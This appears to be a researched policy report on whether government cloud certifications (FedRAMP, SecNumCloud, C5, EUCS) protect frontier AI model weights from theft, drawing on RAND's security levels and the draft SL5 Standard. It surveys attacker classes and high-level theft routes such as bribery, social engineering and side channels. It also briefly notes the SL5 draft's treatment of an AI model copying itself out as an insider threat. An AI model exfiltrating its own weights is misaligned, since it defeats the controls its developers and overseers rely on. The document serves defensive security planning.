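# Are sovereign cloud certification schemes adequate for protecting frontier model weights?

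## Model weights, cloud hosting and what a certificate is

Sovereign cloud certification schemes are government programs for checking whether a commercial cloud service is fit to hold sensitive data. The United States runs FedRAMP, France has SecNumCloud and Germany has C5, while the European Union has spent years drafting a common scheme called EUCS. Public agencies use these schemes to choose where to store data such as administrative records. AI developers now use the same kind of data center to store the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A foreign intelligence service may want those weights, and an employee with access may be willing to sell them. Whether a certificate offers enough protection against such theft depends partly on what weights are and partly on how much of a cloud the certificate covers.

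### What weights are

A language model turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers in those calculations. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of data while a program repeatedly adjusts each number slightly to improve the outputs. The trained weights hold the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes them as sequences of numbers in a file or a series of files.

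The files are large because they hold so many numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at up to a few trillion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a useful example because anyone can download it. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes; the format's scaling factors and some parts stored at higher precision presumably account for the difference. At sixteen bits per number, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

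Outsiders can only guess the size of closed models. Thompson, who tracks model sizes, relays an April 2026 estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. A researcher inferred this from how many facts the model could recall. At four bits per parameter, the weights would take up between 1.6 and 14 terabytes, so the estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude.

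The large size of model weights helps the defender somewhat. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) describes limits on outgoing network traffic that rely on this, because a copy of the weights is large enough to stand out in that traffic. But a copy of a few terabytes also fits on a portable drive.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The report listed only two things a thief would still need, which were computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations. Computing power then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens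 (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The hardware is also sold openly. Dell lists one of its commercial server models as a compatible platform for Kimi K3.

The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that whoever holds the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the result at scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that weights can also reveal some of the developer's techniques. It adds that weights are easier to guard than know-how, because a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across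 documents, conversations and people's heads.

The theft of model weights cannot be reversed. An administrator can cancel a stolen password because it works only while some other system accepts it. Weights depend on no such system, so a copy keeps working whatever the developer does. The same is true of weights that developers publish on purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, hosting sites can deter casual users by taking a model down, but anyone who has stored a copy still has it. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. This gives defenders more reason to focus on prevention, since detecting a theft a week later may help catch the thief but does not recover the stolen copy.

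### Why encrypting the files is not enough

Data can be in storage, moving across a network, or in use inside a processor. Encryption protects stored and moving data well, because a stolen disk or an intercepted transmission is worthless without the key. Data in use is harder to protect because a chip normally has to read a number to multiply by it. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed that AI needs. Any system that runs the model therefore has to decrypt the weights first.

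*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for AI facilities that face the strongest state attackers. It lists four kinds of work that need direct access to weights: training, inference (running the finished model to answer requests), fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into the model's inner workings. During all four, the weights are unencrypted in the memory and computing cores of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic.

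A commercial model answers requests around the clock, so some copy of its weights is always readable somewhere. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in accelerator memory, contrasts training with inference. Training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tighter control. Inference is spread across rented accelerators, shared data centers and distant sites. It uses finished weights that stay the same over millions of requests, so the copies most worth stealing are often in the least controlled settings.

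OpenAI says weights differ from other valuable secrets because they need to be online. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their master keys permanently off the internet, and cryptocurrency owners can do the same with their wallets, but a developer that kept its weights offline would have no product. Newer chips can confine decryption to a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read, an approach called confidential computing. This reduces the number of people who could reach the readable weights, though the chip must still decrypt them. Stored copies also need protection, since a thief could take the weights from one badly protected backup despite the safeguards elsewhere.

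### Who runs which part of a cloud

Suppose an AI developer serves its newest model on several thousand accelerators rented from a cloud provider with a government certificate. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard American reference, calls this arrangement infrastructure as a service. The customer, here the developer, controls the operating systems, storage and applications, but not the infrastructure underneath. The table shows how the staff, code and keys are typically divided between the developer and the provider.

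| Layer | What it contains | Whose staff | Whose code | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Halls, power, cooling, locks | The provider's guards and technicians | The provider's door and alarm systems | The provider, in the form of badges and door keys |
| Hardware | Accelerators, servers, disks, network | The provider's technicians | Built-in software from chip makers and the provider | The chip itself, which carries an identity key from its maker |
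| Virtualization | Software that divides machines among customers | The provider's engineers | The provider's | The provider, through administrator credentials |
| Platform | Operating systems on the rented machines; storage and key services | The developer's for the operating systems, the provider's for the services | Split in the same way | Often the provider's key service, under rules that the developer sets |
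| Application | Inference programs and the weights | The developer's engineers and researchers | The developer's | The developer, whose accounts determine who may decrypt |

The industry calls this division shared responsibility. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, from Amazon's cloud business, makes the provider responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. A developer can instead hand its model to the provider's own inference service, such as Amazon Bedrock, and then the provider runs much of the upper part as well. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* leaves the customer responsible for its data, devices and accounts in every case, and the provider responsible for the physical data center, network and machines. Responsibility for keys is the least clear. NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared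 Responsibility Model* (2024), from the US National Security Agency, calls key management a complex area in which the customer's part varies greatly with the option it picks.

The NSA also warns that customers often assume the provider protects more than it does. Cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions without anyone at the provider reviewing them, and providers are not responsible for detecting intrusions that result from a customer's mistake. In the example, if someone steals the account of a researcher who is allowed to read the weights, the cloud will deliver the files to the thief even though all the provider's controls are working as designed.

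A developer that rents cloud machines relies on people it did not hire. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even where the provider's engineers cannot log in to a rented machine, the provider usually still has a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces through which someone can shut a service down, copy it or change its security settings. OpenAI wants safeguards that keep weights away from unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians, and from anyone who abuses their credentials or recruits them. Developers also add their own access controls. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* covered a 2024 account of how OpenAI ran its own access manager on top of the identity and key services of Microsoft's Azure cloud. For deployments abroad, OpenAI promised in 2025 that nobody would gain access to its models without its direct approval.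 On rented machines, a developer can keep such a promise only with the provider's help.

### What a certificate attests

Cloud customers may test the systems they rent, but they usually cannot test the provider's infrastructure underneath, so the NSA advises them to consider third-party assessments. A certificate is a standardized assessment of this kind. The outcome has a different name in each scheme (an authorization in FedRAMP, a qualification in SecNumCloud and an auditor's attestation in C5), but the procedures are broadly similar.

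Certification begins with a list of controls, which are specific requirements such as encrypting stored data or removing a departing employee's access within a set time. The provider then draws a boundary around the services, sites and staff it is submitting for assessment. A large provider sells many services, and a certificate for some of them does not cover the others. If the accelerators in the example belong to a newer service outside the boundary, the developer is using an uncertified service even though the provider holds a certificate.

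An assessor, usually an independent firm, next collects evidence that the controls exist and operate. It reads policies, inspects settings, interviews staff and checks a sample of records, and some schemes also call for simulated attacks. In some schemes a public authority then grants or refuses the certificate; in others the auditor gives an opinion and customers judge whether it satisfies them. The next stage is surveillance, which means repeated checks and reports of important changes. Surveillance matters because providers change their systems constantly, so between checks a certificate describes the systems as they recently were. The NSA also cautions that providers' safeguards against a harmful update are not necessarily foolproof.

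AWS lists physical and environmental controls as ones that customers inherit in full, so a developer can show an auditor the provider's certificate for those controls. Each party must do its own patching, configuration and staff training. Inherited controls cover the building and the layers above it, up to around the platform layer. Unless the developer also has its own systems assessed, no assessor examines the layer where its researchers access the weights.

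### What "sovereign" adds

A sovereign cloud is, roughly, one under the control of a chosen jurisdiction and shielded from others. The fullest official attempt to measure this is the *EC Cloud sovereignty framework* (2025), which the European Commission wrote for its own purchasing. arc42's *EU CSF*, a guide for software architects, summarises the framework as a test of who controls a service, which jurisdictions affect it and what outside dependencies it has. The framework's eight objectives cover areas including legal and operational matters, supply chains and environmental sustainability. A service receives a level from 0 to 4 and a separate score on 48 criteria. The European Commission's *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026) describes level 2 as data sovereignty, level 3 as technological autonomy and level 4 as full sovereignty. Other official texts use "sovereign" differently.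 Deloitte's *Responding to the new EU tech sovereignty package* found no single definition in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which has four levels of its own.

Much of the demand comes from a legal worry. heise's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a German news report, describes protection from non-EU authorities as especially relevant and links it to the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can order American providers to hand over data they hold abroad. This protects weights only against a foreign government that uses legal channels. An intelligence service that recruits a technician needs no court order, and the nationality of the provider's shareholders will not stop it. Only one of the Commission's eight objectives has "security" in its name.

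### What "adequate" can mean

People who argue over whether a scheme is adequate are sometimes answering different questions. One question is which attackers the scheme is meant to stop. A provider can meet every requirement on a list designed to stop criminals and careless employees, and the developer will still know little about how the cloud would hold up against a state. RAND's five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, can be used to compare the attackers a scheme is designed to stop with those the developer faces.

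Even a scheme that considers the right attacker may have inadequate controls. Requiring providers to encrypt stored data is a sensible defence against almost anyone, but it doesn't protect the readable copy of the weights in accelerator memory. In 2024, OpenAI expected existing audit standards to keep applying to AI infrastructure and new AI-specific standards to be needed as well.

An assessor who reads the policy on technicians' access and samples twenty entry records has established that the procedure exists and that staff followed it on those twenty occasions. The sample gives little evidence of what would happen if someone offered a technician a large bribe. Simulated attacks give better evidence, but only about attackers no more skilled or patient than the testers.

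A scheme can do well on one of these counts and badly on another, so a breach of a certified cloud is hard to interpret without knowing how the intruders got in. The scheme may have been designed for a different kind of attacker, its controls may have been inadequate, or the assessment may have missed a fault.

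## The RAND security levels as a measure of adequacy

RAND built its 2024 scale of attackers and defences so that developers, regulators and outside experts would mean the same thing by a given level of protection. General security frameworks had been moving from fixed levels to letting each organization set its own requirements, which RAND thought reasonable where a company mainly puts its own money at risk. Meanwhile, AI companies were publishing policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models. These policies often named the attackers but did not yet specify measures to stop them.

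### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them and by what the attackers have at the start.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
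| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to the organization | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
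| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes describe operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it limited OC5 to a handful. A developer therefore has to guess whether its model is among the few things that some state most wants to steal, which depends more on what the model can do than on anything about the cloud.

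The budgets can mislead because a state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws and people trained to use them pays only the extra cost of one more operation. RAND warns that estimates based on the full price of developing an attack overstate the cost to such a state.

OC3 is unusual because it groups criminal syndicates with insiders who may have no hacking skill. RAND combines them because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Each class includes the capacities of those below it, so when a state agency pays a data center technician, the attack still counts as a state operation.

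### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's researchers read academic, commercial and government sources and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six came from national security posts in government and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two were specialists in insider threats.

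RAND compiled 38 attack vectors from this material, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND found evidence that attackers had used most of these vectors in real attacks. It included a few others because several experts reported unpublished cases, or because most of those who commented thought the attack likely to emerge.

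The experts then helped score how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* uses a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. Each score applies to one operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft needs further steps.

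| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching an extra, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
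| Side channels, such as electromagnetic leakage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Twenty of the 38 vectors have the top score for OC5, compared with nine for OC4 and two for OC3. Nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one state class, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text. A company could reasonably leave these nine out of its defences only if it plans for criminals but not for states.

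Because the scores assume a poorly defended company, they don't show how a certified cloud would fare. RAND used them mainly to sort defences into levels, placing each measure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it counters. The score for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, so programs against insiders begin at SL3. Side channels first score above 1 at OC4, and protection against electromagnetic leakage begins at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defences.

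This rule accepts some risk, since a score of 1 still allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. If ten independent groups each had a 10 percent chance, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeded. RAND also says that more attempts make a success more likely, though it does not give this calculation.

### Five levels of defence

Each security level has a definition, which names the attackers a system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures that RAND and its experts thought necessary for that. The definitions are short:

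- **SL1** can likely stop amateurs (OC1).
- **SL2** can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2).
- **SL3** can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3).
- **SL4** can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5).

RAND defines its top two levels, SL4 and SL5, as stopping only "most" operations, and for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system does this. A single successful theft is enough to lose the weights permanently, so even a true SL5 system would leave a state attacker some chance of getting them.

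SL2 consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere. It does not address insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level. A cloud could therefore be very well run by commercial standards and still offer little protection against an employee with legitimate access.

At SL3, the defender must assume the attacker has an unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or knowledge of an undisclosed flaw. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, so a system that would stop a syndicate but not a disgruntled researcher does not reach SL3. SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight, because states can be expected to defeat several at once.

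At the most critical points, SL4 also rules out assurances that rest on software or general-purpose hardware, and RAND calls for specialized hardware to enforce the limits. At SL5, weights that are not serving users stay on a network with no outside connection.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to developers' know-how, keeping the attacker classes and the definitions. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel set for know-how. A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales, for example level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

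### Where existing standards fall

RAND's benchmarks include several American government standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which sets rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information on their own systems. It also includes Level 3 of CMMC, the Defense Department's certification program for contractors, which the department was still defining in 2024. The department meant Level 3 to protect information from "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually covers state-backed hackers, but RAND expected it to be useful against persistent non-state attackers.

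At SL4, RAND asks for FedRAMP High, which was then the strictest of FedRAMP's three grades. At SL5, it asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, some of the government's most secret material.

In all these cases RAND adopted the security measures but not the formal approval process. A developer can meet the SL4 benchmark without a FedRAMP certificate, and the SL5 benchmark without government accreditation. The standards RAND drew on are all American. SecNumCloud, C5 and EUCS are not on the scale, so placing them there means comparing their requirements with RAND's one at a time.

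### Why a FedRAMP High cloud is not an SL4 system

RAND placed each standard at the level where its measures become necessary, but did not suggest that those measures are sufficient for that level. Meeting FedRAMP High is not equivalent to reaching SL4, because FedRAMP High is one of 41 measures that SL4 adds. The levels are also cumulative, so an SL4 system needs everything in SL1, SL2 and SL3 as well.

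A cloud provider could not be certified for many of the other measures. SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hacking operations. The team needs a veto over product decisions that would weaken security, and the developer has to vet its investors. Even the FedRAMP item applies to the organization that holds the weights, and a provider's certificate does not cover that organization's own systems.

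Strong security against one kind of attack does not make up for weak security against another, because RAND treats the categories of attack as largely separate paths to the weights. Extra spending on software security, for example, does not stop a bribed employee. RAND also describes a system with excellent security except for one forgotten, less secure copy of the weights, and it scores an OC4 attacker 5 on finding such a copy. Averaging a cloud's scores across controls would hide this kind of gap, and a certificate that covers only some of the paths cannot be read as a partial score towards SL4.

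SL4's rules for storing weights require physical separation from other systems and tight control of every connection. RAND suspected that this was "not feasible with standard service from cloud providers", though a more boutique service might manage it, but it reported no test of any provider. Standard services already run into difficulty at SL3, which requires a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data (RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, in contrast to standard AWS) and rules out sharing machines with other customers.

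Even so, a developer that left a certified cloud for its own server room could easily end up less secure. RAND says that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms, and that small and mid-sized ones are probably better off relying on large, trusted platforms than building their own. Storing weights in a standard provider's data centers also satisfies SL2's requirement for guarded buildings.

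### How far to trust the scale

The scale rests on expert judgement, not on tests in which RAND built systems to its benchmarks and attacked them. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the feasibility scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than strict averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. RAND overruled expert opinion where evidence contradicted it, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

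Public evidence is thinnest for the attackers who matter most here. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate of the threat based only on public cases would therefore be too low. The experts' views converged on OC1 to OC3 but diverged on OC4 and OC5, particularly on side channels and on state access to large stocks of undisclosed flaws.

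The experts disagreed even more about defences. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a good certified cloud and a careful developer might together keep out a state. But no certification scheme can be adequate against OC5 if the second group is right, and a developer that fears such an operation would have to ask whether the model should exist in a form that can be stolen.

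The experts also argued about the burden of the stricter measures, including how few people should have access to the weights. In the later work on know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some people from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. Both groups may be generalizing from the attacks they have seen. The intelligence veterans have seen more of the unpublished attacks, so their view probably deserves more weight on this point.

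RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. No assessor checks systems against them, so a developer that announces it has reached SL3 is giving its own opinion. A separate RAND study of how other high-risk industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, enforce security identified four elements that a compliance regime needs: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The five levels provide only a draft of the requirements. Certification schemes already have a working verification process, but their requirements were not written for model weights.

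The benchmarks can also go out of date while the definitions stay the same. RAND scored which attacks were feasible in 2024 and marked social engineering, password cracking and the AI-specific attacks as likely to change very quickly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If a team of ten can now do what once took a hundred, the measures listed under SL3 may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

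Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers concerns a foreign country stealing weights in secret. RAND does warn that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. A sovereign cloud deliberately puts the weights within reach of one government, and RAND's security levels do little to measure the risk from that government.

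### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. The level might involve facilities like those described in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which are purpose-built for running finished models and have limited connectivity and fixed software. Such facilities would be very different from shared data centers where customers rent machines.

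The task force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5 into something engineers can build. Its first draft, the SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, appeared as version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force's technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing facilities and persuading chip makers to add security features.

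The draft uses the same threat model as RAND's OC5, an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. It mainly considers a developer close to automating its own AI research. According to the draft, a model at that stage is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the company sells, and states would have strong reasons to steal it or to stop a rival from having it.

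The draft also has a broader scope than RAND's scale, covering research, software and the data going into and out of models as well as the weights. It is meant to prevent sabotage in addition to theft. It counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the American catalogue of security controls. It lists the controls that an SL5 facility must add or tighten, and leaves out much of what existing high-security baselines already require. This format was chosen partly because organizations that use the NIST controls could adopt it more easily. FedRAMP draws on the same catalogue, so in principle one could compare the draft with the FedRAMP High requirements to see what a FedRAMP High cloud lacks.

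Version 0.1 does not yet allow this. It says that SL5 needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, but leaves the detailed mapping to future revisions. The planned mapping will start from Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's cloud tier for secret information, and the frameworks behind it, including FedRAMP High. Until the mapping exists, a control may be missing from the draft because a current baseline already covers it or because it has not been worked on yet.

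The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough for SL5 without government help. The government's rules for secure facilities call for an official to accredit the site, but the draft gives that job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Cloud certification uses an outside assessor, so on this point it requires a more independent assessment than the draft standard for the highest security level.

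## What FedRAMP, SecNumCloud, C5 and EUCS assess

RAND started from five classes of attacker and worked out what it would take to stop each one. The officials who wrote the cloud schemes mostly started from the customer's data and asked how much harm its loss would do, and wrote much less about who might want to take it. The schemes are therefore hard to place on RAND's scale, although their wording gives some idea of which attackers the officials had in mind.

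### FedRAMP

FedRAMP dates from 2011 and saves US federal agencies from each having to assess the same cloud service. According to Schellman's *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a briefing from a firm that carries out these assessments, a FedRAMP certificate confirms only that a standardized assessment took place. Each agency must still sign its own Authorization to Operate, in which it accepts the risk of running its system on the service. FedRAMP used to call the outcome an authorization, but dropped the word partly because people took it to mean that FedRAMP had accepted the risk on the agencies' behalf.

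FedRAMP's requirements come from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 Standard also builds on. Until 2026 FedRAMP had three baselines, Low, Moderate and High, and Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* lists 156, 323 and 410 controls for them in the 2023 edition. The labels came from a federal standard under which an agency rates how much harm it would suffer if its information leaked, changed or became unavailable. High-impact data gets more controls because its loss would do more harm, and the rating does not depend on who the attacker is.

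Even the shortest list, for FedRAMP's Class B (the successor to Low), requires 155 controls under the older of FedRAMP's two certification paths (FedRAMP, 2026). They range from account management, personnel screening and penetration testing (a simulated attack) to emergency lighting and protection against water damage. All would make sense for almost any computer system, and none mentions AI models.

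In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced guidance scattered across many documents with a single set of Consolidated Rules, which it expects to support until 31 December 2028 (*Changelog*, 2026). Providers can follow one of two paths. Rev5, named after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue, uses the lists of controls. The newer path, 20x, uses "Key Security Indicators" instead and asks for measurable evidence that the provider meets them.

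Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, including providers that already hold Rev5 certificates. FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certificates on 11 June 2027. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, providers that fail to adapt will lose their certificates, and FedRAMP will update the rules every year.

An independent firm recognized by FedRAMP carries out the assessment. For Class B, the firm must have finished within three months of the application, and the provider must have checked its own documents within the previous seven days. FedRAMP tells assessors to inspect and test the running service to establish whether the provider did what it documented and whether the result works as intended, which gives better evidence than written policies.

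After certification, the provider reports and holds a review meeting every quarter. It no longer needs permission before making significant changes. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the most consequential changes require 30 business days' advance notice. For most others, the provider must give notice no later than ten business days after finishing the change, and routine maintenance requires no notice. The notices go to FedRAMP and the agencies, so a private AI developer on the same cloud may not be notified unless its contract requires it.

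### Why Class D is not a security rating

The Consolidated Rules also replaced Low, Moderate and High with four Certification Classes. Class A is an entry tier for pilots and uses with negligible risk. FedRAMP's marketplace guide lists Low, Moderate and High as the historical counterparts of B, C and D, so readers could easily take the letters as new names for the old levels.

FedRAMP says its "Certification Classes indicate the level of assurance provided, not the level of security". A class describes how much evidence the provider has promised to supply, in what detail and how often. Schellman gives the example of a requirement that a Class D provider has to recheck every few hours but a Class B provider might recheck monthly. FedRAMP says many services with world-class security programs are willing to pay only for Class A or B because they want to keep government prices in line with commercial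 ones. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, it called the classes "unrelated to the overall security" of a service.

A Class D FedRAMP service may well be better defended than a typical Class B service, but the class does not guarantee it. Professionals still get this wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine, for example, describes the classes as representing the level of security that the service will provide. FedRAMP's own guidance may partly explain the error, since it lets agencies use a class as a quick gauge of a provider's investment in security and sets a presumption that Class D is adequate for most agency systems, whatever their impact level.

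Rules on protecting weights that cite "FedRAMP High", as RAND's does at SL4, refer to a label FedRAMP no longer issues. Replacing it with "Class D" would turn a requirement about controls into one largely about reporting. Providers in Classes C and D commit to giving federal agencies information that, according to FedRAMP, they would typically never share with private customers, so an AI developer could rent a Class D service and see little of the evidence behind its class.

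Class D under Rev5 still uses the old High control list, which limits the damage for now. But Schellman reports that FedRAMP has withdrawn most of the values it used to set within the controls and lets providers choose and justify their own. FedRAMP has also stopped requiring standard configuration benchmarks. As a result, two providers can now meet the same control with quite different settings.

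New services may also struggle to get Class D. FedRAMP grants it only to providers with a sponsoring agency, and the 20x path did not offer it when it opened to the public. In June 2026 FedRAMP still described a Class D pilot as upcoming. Unless 20x offers Class D by 11 June 2027, a provider that has not yet applied will have no regular way to obtain it.

A rule meant to achieve what RAND wanted would work better if it named a specific edition of a control list, set the values in that list, and separately specified which reports the developer must receive. RAND's own benchmark still makes sense if "FedRAMP High" means the High baseline in force when RAND wrote in 2024.

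### Federal data and the FedRAMP boundary

Under the new rules, the provider sets the boundary. The boundary must include anything likely to store, process or transmit federal customer data, and anything that could affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Schellman stresses that nothing else has to be included.

A private developer's weights are not federal customer data. If the developer rents several thousand accelerators from a certified provider, those machines are inside the FedRAMP boundary only if the provider also has them assessed for agency use. Even then, FedRAMP protects the weights incidentally, because the provider uses the same guards, technicians and management software for the agencies' data. That protection may be substantial, but the developer's inference code and researchers remain outside the boundary.

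The focus on federal data also narrows what providers must report. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the new definition of a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If a thief copied a developer's weights and touched nothing else, FedRAMP's rules would not require the provider to report the theft, and the developer would have to rely on its contract to find out.

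A developer that sells its model to agencies as a cloud service becomes a provider itself, and the boundary then includes the code and engineers behind that service. It also includes the servers that hold the weights, because they process the agencies' requests. Other copies of the weights may stay outside the boundary, and a thief could take one from the developer's research cluster without affecting any agency's data.

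In its May preview, FedRAMP closed the newer 20x path to providers that run their own infrastructure, so developers with their own data centers can use only Rev5 until FedRAMP extends 20x to them.

American cloud policy also conflicts with RAND's SL3 requirement for a dedicated cloud network. In its 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, the White House budget office told the program not to require or encourage providers to build separate offerings for the government. A provider could follow this policy by moving agencies onto its ordinary commercial cloud and still be certified.

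### SecNumCloud

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, itself decides whether a service qualifies for SecNumCloud. Version 3.2 of its *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets out the rules. They follow the structure of ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and add further requirements. The main change in version 3.2 was protection against non-European law.

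According to Chapter 4, SecNumCloud aims for a level of security suitable for data where an incident would have a "significant" consequence for the customer, and it ensures that providers follow the good practice in ANSSI's guide to computer hygiene. ANSSI adds that a qualified service does not automatically comply with the French state's own security policy, and that data marked *Diffusion Restreinte*, a French marking for sensitive information below the classified levels, needs additional measures.

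In its brochure for providers, *SecNumCloud pour les fournisseurs de services cloud*, ANSSI promises robustness against the most common cyberattacks ("les plus courantes"). On RAND's scale, this wording plausibly covers OC1 and OC2 and perhaps much of what criminal groups do at OC3. A SecNumCloud service might also withstand a year-long intelligence operation against one AI company, but ANSSI does not promise this, because such an operation is not a common attack. An earlier edition of the rules mentioned an advanced level of qualification, which ANSSI removed in version 3.1.

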